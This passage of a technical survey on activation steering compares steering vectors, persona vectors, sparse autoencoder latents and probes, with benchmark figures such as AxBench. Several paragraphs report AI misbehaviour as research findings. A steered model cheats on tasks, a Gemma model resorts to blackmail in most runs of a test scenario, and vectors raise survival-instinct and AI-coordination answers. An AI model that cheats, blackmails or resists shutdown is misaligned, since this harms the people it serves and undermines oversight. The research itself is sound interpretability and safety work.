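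The range of useful steering strengths can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) added mean-difference vectors for harmful behaviour at the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B. At a strength of 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was harmful. At 3, only 63 were coherent, and at 5, only 4. The trade-off also appears with sparse autoencoder latents. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) used them to steer a model towards seven kinds of question, and fluency fell as the strength grew.

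Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest strength at which the output hasn't clearly degenerated, then searching below it for the strength at which the output expresses the concept most without losing more than a set amount of quality. This search has to be repeated for each task. Their theory also implies that the best strength varies from prompt to prompt, which a fixed $\alpha$ ignores.

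### Contrastive Activation Addition

Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 chat models towards and away from seven behaviours, using vectors computed from pairs of multiple-choice answers. For each behaviour, the table gives the 13B model's average probability of choosing the matching answer on 50 new questions.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
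| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Adding the vector raised the probability for six of the seven behaviours, and subtracting it lowered the probability for all seven. Steering was less consistent when the 7B model wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4 rated on a ten-point scale. The preference for immediate rewards rose from 1.65 to 4.38, but refusal stayed at 4.62, and subtracting the vector for coordination with other AIs slightly increased that behaviour. (Arditi and others concluded in 2024 that a single direction largely accounts for refusal in chat models.)

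### Persona vectors and later work

In 2025, Chen and others, some of them at Anthropic, introduced persona vectors, which are mean-difference vectors for character traits. They studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Their procedure needs only a plain-language description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). Adding a vector induced the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). The vectors also predicted how a model's personality would shift during fine-tuning on narrow data.

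Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, measured how far such a vector can push a model while its text stays coherent. They recomputed persona vectors for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and added three traits, including humour. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for both the trait and coherence. The researchers then averaged the highest trait score attainable at each coherence level from 80 upwards. Adding the vector to Qwen's residual stream after a full layer, as Chen and others had done, gave modest averages of 14.3 for evil, 22.7 for sycophancy and 17.8 for humour.

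Izawa and colleagues got a better trade-off when they steered only three attention heads in one layer, chosen because they contributed most to the persona vectors. The score for humour rose from 17.8 to 60.7. When they added and subtracted six traits, steering the heads was best in 11 of 12 cases on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. They attribute the difference to unrelated information in the residual stream, which the vector picks up and amplifies. But in two larger models, similar heads were spread over several layers.

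Anthropic has since steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that adding a "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often on tasks, while adding a "calm" vector made it cheat less. *Gemotions*, a small outside replication on Gemma 4 31B, used a scenario in which the model can resort to blackmail. The model did so in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with desperation added, 82% with calm added and 91% with calm subtracted. These effects are in the expected direction but small. If each condition had 100 runs, the standard error of the 86% alone would be 3.5 points.

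More than one vector can steer the same behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models away from sycophancy with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built Contrastive Activation Addition vector on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen, although the role vectors pointed in quite different directions from the purpose-built one.

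How well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that steering worked well for personality traits and misalignment but poorly for imitating public figures. This is plausible, since adding the same vector at every token can change a model's manner but can't easily supply a specific fact when it is needed.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

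Steering can backfire on many inputs even when its average effect is in the intended direction. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they measured how the score of the answer that matches the behaviour, minus the score of the other answer, changed as the steering strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5. This difference should have risen, but in several datasets it fell for almost half of the questions.

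Part of the variation came from the format of the answers. Some vectors worked better when the matching answer was labelled "A", and others when it was "B", even though both were equally common in the training data. Balancing the labels keeps the letter out of the average difference, but it doesn't guarantee the vector has the same effect on both kinds of question.

A fixed push can have opposite effects because the later layers aren't linear. If $g(h)$ is the difference between the two answers' scores, a small push changes it by about

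$$\alpha\, u\cdot\nabla g(h)$$

The steering vector $u$ and its strength are the same for every question, but the gradient $\nabla g(h)$ depends on the activation $h$. Steering has the opposite of the intended effect wherever the gradient points away from $u$.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering shifted Llama 2 7B the wrong way on about a third of all questions. In individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. These figures count every shift in the wrong direction, however slight, so the share of answers that flipped may be much smaller.

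A researcher can often spot datasets where steering will backfire before steering, by checking for overlapping classes and scattered pair differences, the two warning signs from Braun's experiments. However, the evidence for these signs comes from only one old model and questions with two possible answers.

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, for instance by adding an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked, but less well on average, particularly on Qwen. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people often steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

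Directions from sparse autoencoders have similar problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single latents from Gemma-2-2B's activations in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in token scores. Few latents changed the scores in a consistent direction. The effects were more orderly for latents tied to facts, such as a city's country, than for those involved in copying text from the prompt.

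A single direction is sometimes not enough. In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered robot-control models by strengthening a set of directions typical of successful attempts relative to other directions. This raised success rates by over 20 percentage points in simulation and 40 on real robots, and worked better than adding a single vector.

### Damage that benchmarks miss

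Panickssery and colleagues measured the effect of steering on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with each question reduced to two options so that guessing gives 0.5. Although they concluded that steering had no significant effect, subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 0.63 to 0.57, a loss of nearly half the margin above chance. Most of the other vectors did less harm, and some scores rose slightly.

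Even an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that a steered model is still coherent. Izawa and colleagues found that the score moved by at most 0.5% for all traits except hallucination, including at strengths where the model's free-form answers had already become incoherent. One likely reason is that an MMLU answer is a single letter, while errors in a long answer build on each other. Instruction-following scores fell modestly, but only at higher strengths than coherence did. Perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, did not reliably track coherence either. Coherence also collapsed at lower strengths when they added a trait than when they subtracted it.

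Quality losses are common in other studies too. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steered answers averaged 49.3 out of 100 for coherence and 44.0 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports average coherence between 56 and 71 on OLMo-3-7B, with the best results from vectors computed on dialogue. A user would notice losses of this size, so a steering result is hard to interpret without a measure of text quality.

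### Effects on unrelated concepts in image models

Unwanted effects are easier to measure in image classification, where each image has a known correct answer. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) removed concept directions from the final activations of three image models and passed the result to a classifier. They use the term "collateral damage" for the loss of accuracy on images without the concept. Ideally this loss is zero, because those images have no concept to remove.

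One test used photographs of faces with 39 attributes, such as smiling or being bald, and a classifier used to tell men from women. Another used pairs of images that differed only by a watermark, which lowered the classifier's accuracy. The researchers measured what fraction of this loss remained after they removed the watermark direction. A value of 0 means removal worked perfectly, and 1 means it didn't help. The table shows results for DINOv2 on faces and SigLIP on two watermark tests. A linear support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap.

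| Direction | AUROC, faces | Collateral damage, faces (points) | Watermark effect left, test 1 | Watermark effect left, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.83 | 15.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| LAT | 0.56 | 2.77 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

The difference in means did badly on faces, probably because the attributes are correlated with sex. If 95% of the people wearing lipstick are women, compared with 30% of the others, the difference in means for lipstick contains 0.65 times the average difference between women and men, and removing it also removes information the classifier needs. A trained classifier can cancel out much of this shared part. Consistent with this explanation, the average cosine between an attribute's direction and that of its most similar attribute was 0.82 for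 the difference in means, compared with 0.17 for the support vector machine.

Removing a direction that the classifier ignores does no collateral damage, so low damage alone doesn't make a direction good for removal. One method based on sparse autoencoders scored 0.01 for collateral damage on faces, although its directions for different attributes were almost identical. The face data contain no matched images with and without an attribute, so they can't show whether removal succeeded.

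The watermark pairs do allow that check, and on them the difference in means removed far more of the unwanted effect than either classifier did. LAT did best, as one would hope when the two images in each pair differ only in the concept. But when Zaigrajew and colleagues blurred the images or added noise instead of a watermark, removing a single direction restored little of the lost accuracy, whichever of these methods had produced the direction.

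## AxBench: detection and steering compared on 500 concepts

AxBench tests both detection and steering on hundreds of concepts, far more than most studies described so far. Wu and colleagues built it to compare sparse autoencoders with difference-in-means, linear probes, prompting and fine-tuning on the same data. Difference-in-means beat sparse autoencoders on both tasks. Several later papers argue that the benchmark used the wrong sparse autoencoder latents, and some report much higher steering scores.

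### Where the concepts and texts come from

AxBench's concepts are short descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, such as "error messages related to system calls and file operations". They come from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring sparse autoencoders, and were usually written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

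This choice guarantees that every concept has a latent with a matching label. But it makes the sparse autoencoder's score depend on the label's accuracy. If a latent's label is wrong, the latent will do badly on texts that fit the label, while a direction computed from those texts is unaffected.

Each concept has 144 training texts and about 72 test texts. The test set also contains hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For baseball, a hard negative might be a text about a pitcher of water. The training set has none, so no method can learn to reject them from examples.

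GPT-4o-mini assigned each concept a genre (text, code or maths), and the concept's positive texts all answer instructions from that genre. The ordinary negatives are 70% text, 15% code and 15% maths. For a code concept, a detector that only distinguished code from the other genres would score the positives above 85% of the ordinary negatives and equal to the rest, giving an AUROC of 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925.

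### How the judge scores a steered answer

To test steering, Wu and colleagues took ten everyday instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models, and generated answers at 14 steering strengths. Five instructions served to choose the best strength for that concept, and the other five to score it. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept ($c$), how well it relates to the instruction ($i$) and how fluent it is ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

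$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

| Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

An answer scores 0 if it explains perfectly how to pack a suitcase but never mentions baseball, or if it is a fluent essay on baseball that ignores the suitcase. A method therefore can't score well by steering too hard or not at all, and low averages mostly reflect failed answers rather than mediocre ones. For example, an average of 0.24 could come from 16% of answers scoring 1.5 and the rest scoring 0.

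### Detection results

The table gives AUROC averaged over the four layers. It also gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that contain the concept) and recall (the share of texts with the concept that are flagged). Wu and colleagues measured F1 with the concept in half the texts, and again after adding 3,600 texts without it, which lowered the share to about 1%.

| Method | AUROC | F1, 50% positive | F1, 1% positive |
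|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Language model asked to rate the text | 0.929 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | – | – |
| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

The top three AUROCs don't differ significantly. (Wu and colleagues give the maximum as their rule for combining token scores when they define the task, but the mean when they report the results, so it is unclear which one produced these numbers.)

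The latents with matching descriptions detected concepts poorly. Their AUROC of 0.695 is what we would see if 39% of them were perfect detectors and the rest were no better than chance. Their F1 of 0.74 on balanced data is close to the 0.67 that a detector would get by flagging every text.

Most of this failure comes from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and picked the latent with the highest AUROC on the 144 training texts, the average AUROC on test texts rose to 0.917, which closes 90% of the gap to difference-in-means. So the sparse autoencoders usually contained a latent that detects the concept, but finding it required the same labelled texts that difference-in-means uses to compute a slightly better direction.

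Word counts did nearly as well, at 0.914. Many of the concepts are tied to particular words, and a language model generating text for a concept tends to repeat its vocabulary. A high AUROC on AxBench is therefore weak evidence that a method detects anything more abstract than word choice. The advantage of activations is clearer when the concept is rare. When only 1% of examples are positive, difference-in-means leads word counts by 0.21 in F1, compared with 0.03 on balanced data.

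### Steering results

The steering table includes two fine-tuning methods as references. LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains an edit to its activations. For prompting, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to bring in the concept, then put that instruction before the request. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method scored higher than the latent with the matching description, with ties counting as half.

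| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
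| Latent with the matching description | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 | 50.0% |
| Latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

(The text of the paper gives win rates of 61.6% for difference-in-means and 88.0% for ReFT-r1, but the results for the four layers average to the figures here.)

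Choosing the latent with labels greatly improved detection but slightly lowered the steering score. The contrast is sharper for the linear probe, which detects concepts as well as difference-in-means but steers worse than an unsupervised latent. This would be expected if the probe puts weight on coordinates that only cancel noise.

In steering, difference-in-means beats sparse autoencoder latents by 0.120 and 0.131 at the earlier layer of each model, but by only 0.027 and 0.018 at the later one. The paper's title, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*, is true of steering with difference-in-means, although both methods mostly fail at the later layers. Prompting scores almost four times as high as difference-in-means on average, with a larger lead on the larger model, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants a model to mention a particular topic.

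### ReFT-r1

Wu and colleagues' own method, rank-1 representation finetuning or ReFT-r1, learns one direction $w$ of length 1 for both tasks. It works as follows:

1. For each token $i$ of a training text, compute the detection score $a_i = \max(0,\ h_i\cdot w)$.
2. Average the $k$ highest scores in the text to get a steering strength $s$.
3. Replace every activation $h_i$ with $h_i + s\,w$ and let the model predict the response in the training text.
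4. Adjust $w$ to make that response more probable, while also reducing the scores outside the top $k$. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x) + \lambda\sum_{i\,\notin\,\text{top }k} a_i$$

where $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the response, and the probabilities come from the steered model. If four tokens score 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, and $k$ is 2, the strength is 2, every activation moves by $2w$, and the penalty is $0.5\lambda$.

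The first term rewards directions that change the output in the right way. Neither averaging nor a classifier's loss does this. The second term keeps the detection score low on most tokens, so the concept stands out where it occurs. ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 for steering, more than twice the score of difference-in-means, and was not significantly worse at detection. At every level of instruction-following, its outputs also expressed the concept more strongly than those of any other steering vector. It came close to prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model, but on the larger model it reached at most 59% of the prompting score.

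Training a plain vector on the language-modelling loss alone gave a steering score of only 0.026. This result doesn't show that the detection part of ReFT-r1 is essential, because the vector had no fixed length and Wu and colleagues multiplied it by strengths based on its own detection scores. Those strengths may have been far from the one used in training.

ReFT-r1 can work without examples of a new concept. Wu and colleagues trained directions for about 16,000 concepts, then fine-tuned a language model to predict a concept's direction from its description. On 500 held-out descriptions, the predicted directions detected the concepts with AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.965 at layer 20 of the two models, close to the 0.965 and 0.966 of directions trained on examples. The steering scores dropped more, from 0.509 to 0.415 and from 0.630 to 0.466, but were still well above those of difference-in-means.

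### Input scores and output scores

Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to the automatic descriptions, which tend to be about single words. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that many of the latents were unsuitable for steering. They distinguish latents that mainly respond to certain inputs from latents that mainly promote certain outputs, and define a score for each.

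Both scores start from the 20 tokens that a latent's writing direction favours most when multiplied directly by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly. They find the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute

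$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among the model's predictions, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the latent amplified minus $P$ without. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is close to 1 for any token near the top, and the score is roughly the gain in probability.

Two latents in Gemma-2-2B show how input and output scores can differ. A layer 8 latent that activates on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near 0. Amplifying it weakly has no effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer 22 latent for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it makes the model continue "She saw a" with a description of a girl whose hair was a mess.

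Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents in each layer of both models. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late layers, and few latents had both. Latents with both often promoted words that are only associated with the concept. For instance, amplifying a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

They then applied the output score to AxBench's concepts on the 9B model, keeping only the latents above a threshold.

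| Latents steered | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Wu and colleagues, no filter | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Wu and colleagues, difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |

Filtering multiplies the score of Arad and colleagues' latents by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They describe the result as a nearly threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues, but their latents score far higher than the original ones even without the filter. At layer 31, three quarters of the total gain comes from changes in the experiment rather than from choosing better latents.

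Arad and colleagues used a different judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), different instructions and a different rule for choosing the steering strength. They also averaged each rating over five answers and then took the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean for each answer and then average. Suppose one answer is all about baseball but ignores the instruction, with ratings (2, 0, 2), and another follows the instruction but ignores baseball, with ratings (0, 2, 2). Both answers fail, and Wu and colleagues' method gives an average of 0. Averaging first gives (1, 1, 2), whose harmonic mean is 1.2. Because the harmonic mean is concave, averaging first never gives a lower score.

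The difference-in-means row in the table comes from Wu and colleagues' experiment. Arad and colleagues didn't rerun the method in their own set-up, so the comparison with their filtered latents isn't fair. As a rough guess, if the new set-up had raised difference-in-means by the same factor as the unfiltered latents, it would have scored about 0.49 and 0.44, only slightly below the filtered latents.

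The concepts differ as well, because the filter drops a concept whose latent scores badly instead of finding a better latent for it. Among random latents, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The surviving concepts each have a latent that easily promotes a few particular words, and they are probably easier for difference-in-means too. A fair test would rerun difference-in-means on the surviving concepts with the same judge. Difference-in-means can still provide a steering vector for a concept that the filter dropped.

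### Latents chosen by Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen changed both the latents and the labels. They took latents from the sparsest Gemma Scope autoencoders for their layers, with about ten latents active per token, and matched them with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums. They scored each latent-tag pair as if the tag applied to one post in a thousand, which penalises false positives heavily. Then they dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs per forum.

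They steered layers 17 and 32 of Gemma-2-9B by setting the latent to a fixed value on every token. On several forums, the average score was close to Wu and colleagues' LoRA result, around 0.6, but prompting did better. The method also worked at layer 17, which they had not used to tune it.

Unlike Arad and colleagues, they reproduced the original result. They tested 100 random latents with their Neuronpedia descriptions and got steering scores largely consistent with those of Wu and colleagues. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from the judge or the scoring, although they chose each strength using 15 instructions instead of five, which should help a little.

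The concepts are different, though. A tag such as "baseball" names a broad, familiar topic, which is easier to work into an answer than a description of error messages from system calls. Prompting also scored clearly higher on the tags than on the descriptions, so the tags are easier for at least one other method. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA and difference-in-means scores from the original benchmark and didn't rerun either method on the tags, so the latents that came close to LoRA were tested on easier concepts than LoRA was.

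Easier concepts can't explain the whole gain. On the concept rating alone, latents with Neuronpedia descriptions scored well below prompting, while latents with tags scored almost as high as prompting. The choice of latents also mattered, since the ones the procedure selected steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions. The output score contributed only modestly, and the autoencoders' sparsity made little difference.

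Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge sometimes gave a concept rating of 0 to answers on a closely related topic, or even on the right one. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, each such error gives a good answer a score of 0, which lowers the results of every method. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents controlled damage to the model and consider it useful mainly in research, where it can confirm that a label describes what a latent does.

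### A retest of the output score

In 2026, several groups looked for other ways to tell which latents will steer well. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language-model agent to describe what activates each latent and what the latent promotes when amplified. For 70.7% of the 215 latents with reliable descriptions of both, the two descriptions had different meanings. One latent is active on text about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another is active on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". A label based only on the activating texts would mislead anyone steering with these latents.

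They also retested the output score with AxBench's official code, on 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Without a filter, the average steering score was 0.140, close to the original 0.151. Filtering by the output score did not improve this, but filtering by the agent's descriptions raised it by 23.2% on average across different shares of latents kept, to about 0.17. Difference-in-means scored 0.178 at the same layer in the original benchmark, without dropping any concepts.

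This narrows down why Arad and colleagues' unfiltered scores were so high, though it doesn't refute their result, which was for the 9B model. When Liu, Li and colleagues used Arad and colleagues' rule to choose strengths, the score on the 2B model fell from 0.140 to 0.105. If the rule has a similar effect on the 9B model, the high scores must come from the judge, the instructions or the order of averaging.

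*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports better results from selecting latents by a related measure, Δ Token Confidence, which is how much amplifying a latent changes the model's next-token predictions. This selection raised the AxBench judge's scores on three models, with the largest relative gain on Gemma-2-2B, where the output score had failed.

### How hard a latent has to be pushed

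The best steering strength varies from latent to latent, and finding it takes many runs. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict it from the sparse autoencoder's weights alone. For latents related to refusal, they recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points.

Latents whose writing directions have close neighbours needed less steering strength. If two writing directions have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, steering along one with a strength of 4 also moves the activation by 2 along the other. When the neighbours promote the same behaviour, their effects add up. The rank correlation between a latent's average similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours and the strength it required was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The correlation was weaker on Llama-3.1-8B and disappeared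 in the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B.

This helps to rank latents but not to set the strength, since the same measures explained almost none of the variation in its size. Khan and colleagues also didn't measure side effects. A latent that also shifts neighbouring latents may need less strength because it is less specific.

### Steering with many latents at once

A sparse autoencoder often splits one concept over several latents, so the best single latent may capture only part of it. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) therefore steered with sets of latents in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*. They ranked latents by how well their activity separates positive from negative examples, took the top ones, and added latents with similar writing directions, with less weight. The steering vector is the sum of the chosen writing directions, each multiplied by the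 latent's average activity.

They ran difference-in-means and a linear probe on the same tasks, which neither of the earlier replies did. The table shows percentage success rates for one of their four ranking methods, the one based on mutual information between a latent's activity and the model's behaviour. "Conflict" means steering the model when the prompt contradicts what it has memorised.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: conflict | sentiment | detoxification | Gemma-2-2B: conflict | sentiment | detoxification |
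|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 62.8 | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference in means | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
| Linear probe | 65.4 | 47.6 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 63.5 |
| Top latents | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 71.3 |
| Top latents and neighbours | 71.3 | 66.9 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 46.4 | 75.5 |

The latents did better than difference-in-means in five of the six columns. Their lead was large on Llama and small on Gemma, and most of the Llama lead was present before neighbours were added. This comparison is better evidence for sparse autoencoders than either reply to AxBench, because it uses the same tasks and measure for every method.

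This method uses the sparse autoencoder differently, however. It still computes the vector from labelled positive and negative examples, as difference-in-means does, and uses the autoencoder to filter out components that look irrelevant. The measure also has no equivalent of AxBench's instruction rating, so an answer could count as a success while ignoring the request. On Llama's sentiment task, fluency was slightly lower for the latents with neighbours (4.26) than for difference-in-means (4.37), which suggests that the latents steered somewhat more strongly. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) avoids such differences in strength by comparing steering methods at strengths that shift the model's output distribution equally.

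The probe beat difference-in-means in four of the six columns, although it barely worked on two of the Gemma tasks. Its last-place ranking in the AxBench table therefore does not hold in general.

### Directions computed from gradients

ReFT-r1 steers well because its training takes the model's output into account. Gradients can also take the output into account, with less compute. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared activations and gradients on 15 tasks and ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters.

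Each of their examples has two possible continuations, such as "she" and "he" in the same sentence. Difference-in-means subtracts the activations at the two words. The gradient version uses the activation $h_i$ just before the word and asks which small change to it would make "she" more likely relative to "he". Averaged over $N$ examples, the direction is

$$w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_{h_i}\Big[\log p(\text{she}) - \log p(\text{he})\Big]$$

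Averaging the gradients aims directly at the effect on the output, since steering backfires on examples whose gradient points away from the vector.

Drechsel and Herbold measured steering by how much it changed the probability of the target word, averaged over steering towards the word and away from it. They allowed only strengths that left general language modelling almost intact. For a model with an average loss of 3 per token, the loss could rise by only about 0.04.

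Difference-in-means on activations was the best detector. Difference-in-means on gradients had about twice as much effect on the output as the activation version, but this advantage largely disappeared when the researchers used all layers together instead of choosing one. Averaging gradients with respect to the model's weights and then changing those weights produced the strongest steering. Single latents from pretrained sparse autoencoders were worse than difference-in-means at detection and had the weakest steering effect of all the methods, shifting the target's probability by 0.05 on average.

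The design puts difference-in-means at a disadvantage in steering. Before the word appears, the two versions of a sentence have identical activations, so the researchers had to compute the direction at the word itself and apply it one step earlier. Latents can instead be chosen by their activity before the word, which raised their effect from 0.05 to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods.

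These results are not directly comparable with those of AxBench, which averages activations over whole texts and judges whole answers. Drechsel and Herbold score the probability of a single word, which the gradients are computed to raise. They did not test whether a gradient direction can also keep a long answer fluent and on topic.

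## Probes on raw activations against probes on sparse autoencoder features

AxBench scored latents one at a time. A classifier can combine several latents, which should help when a sparse autoencoder spreads a concept over more than one. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and MIT compared such classifiers, called sparse probes, with dense probes on raw activations. Sparse probes did better in some comparisons, but much of their advantage disappeared when researchers trained an equally good probe on the raw activations.

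### Why a sparse probe might overfit less

A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, enough to fit chance patterns in a few hundred texts. A sparse probe on 16 latents has only 16. If those latents represent, say, baseball and closely related topics, the probe can use little else. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore expected sparse probes to help when examples are few, one class is rare, some labels are wrong, or the test texts differ in kind from the training texts. They expected the dense probe to do better with plenty of clean data, because latents lose some of the information in an activation.

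Choosing the latents also takes labelled data, which this argument leaves out. Suppose a researcher has five baseball texts and five others. A score unrelated to baseball has a 1/126 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other. Among 16,384 such scores, about 130 would do so by chance. Real latents are inactive on most texts, so the actual number is smaller, but a researcher with a small sample can still choose the wrong latents.

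### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The texts were 5 to 1,024 tokens long. The researchers applied the probes to the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

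To choose latents, they computed how much the average value of each latent $z_i$ differs between the two classes:

$$d_i = \left|\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_+} z_{j,i}^+ - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-} z_{j,i}^-\right|$$

Each sparse autoencoder probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes. This selection rule computes a difference in means over latents instead of raw activations and keeps the largest coordinates. The probes used Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents.

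Five methods used the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the leading principal components
- nearest neighbours, which gives a text the label most common among the training texts closest to it
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

### Choosing on validation data

Kantamneni and colleagues compare methods by checking whether sparse probes add anything for someone who already has the five baselines. They call this rule the "quiver of arrows".

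1. Train the five baselines, pick the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and record its AUROC on test data.
2. Add the sparse probes to the candidates, pick again on validation data, and record the test AUROC of the new choice.
3. Subtract the first test score from the second.

If a baseline does best on the validation data both times, the difference is zero. The difference is positive only if a sparse probe does best on the validation data and also does better on the test data.

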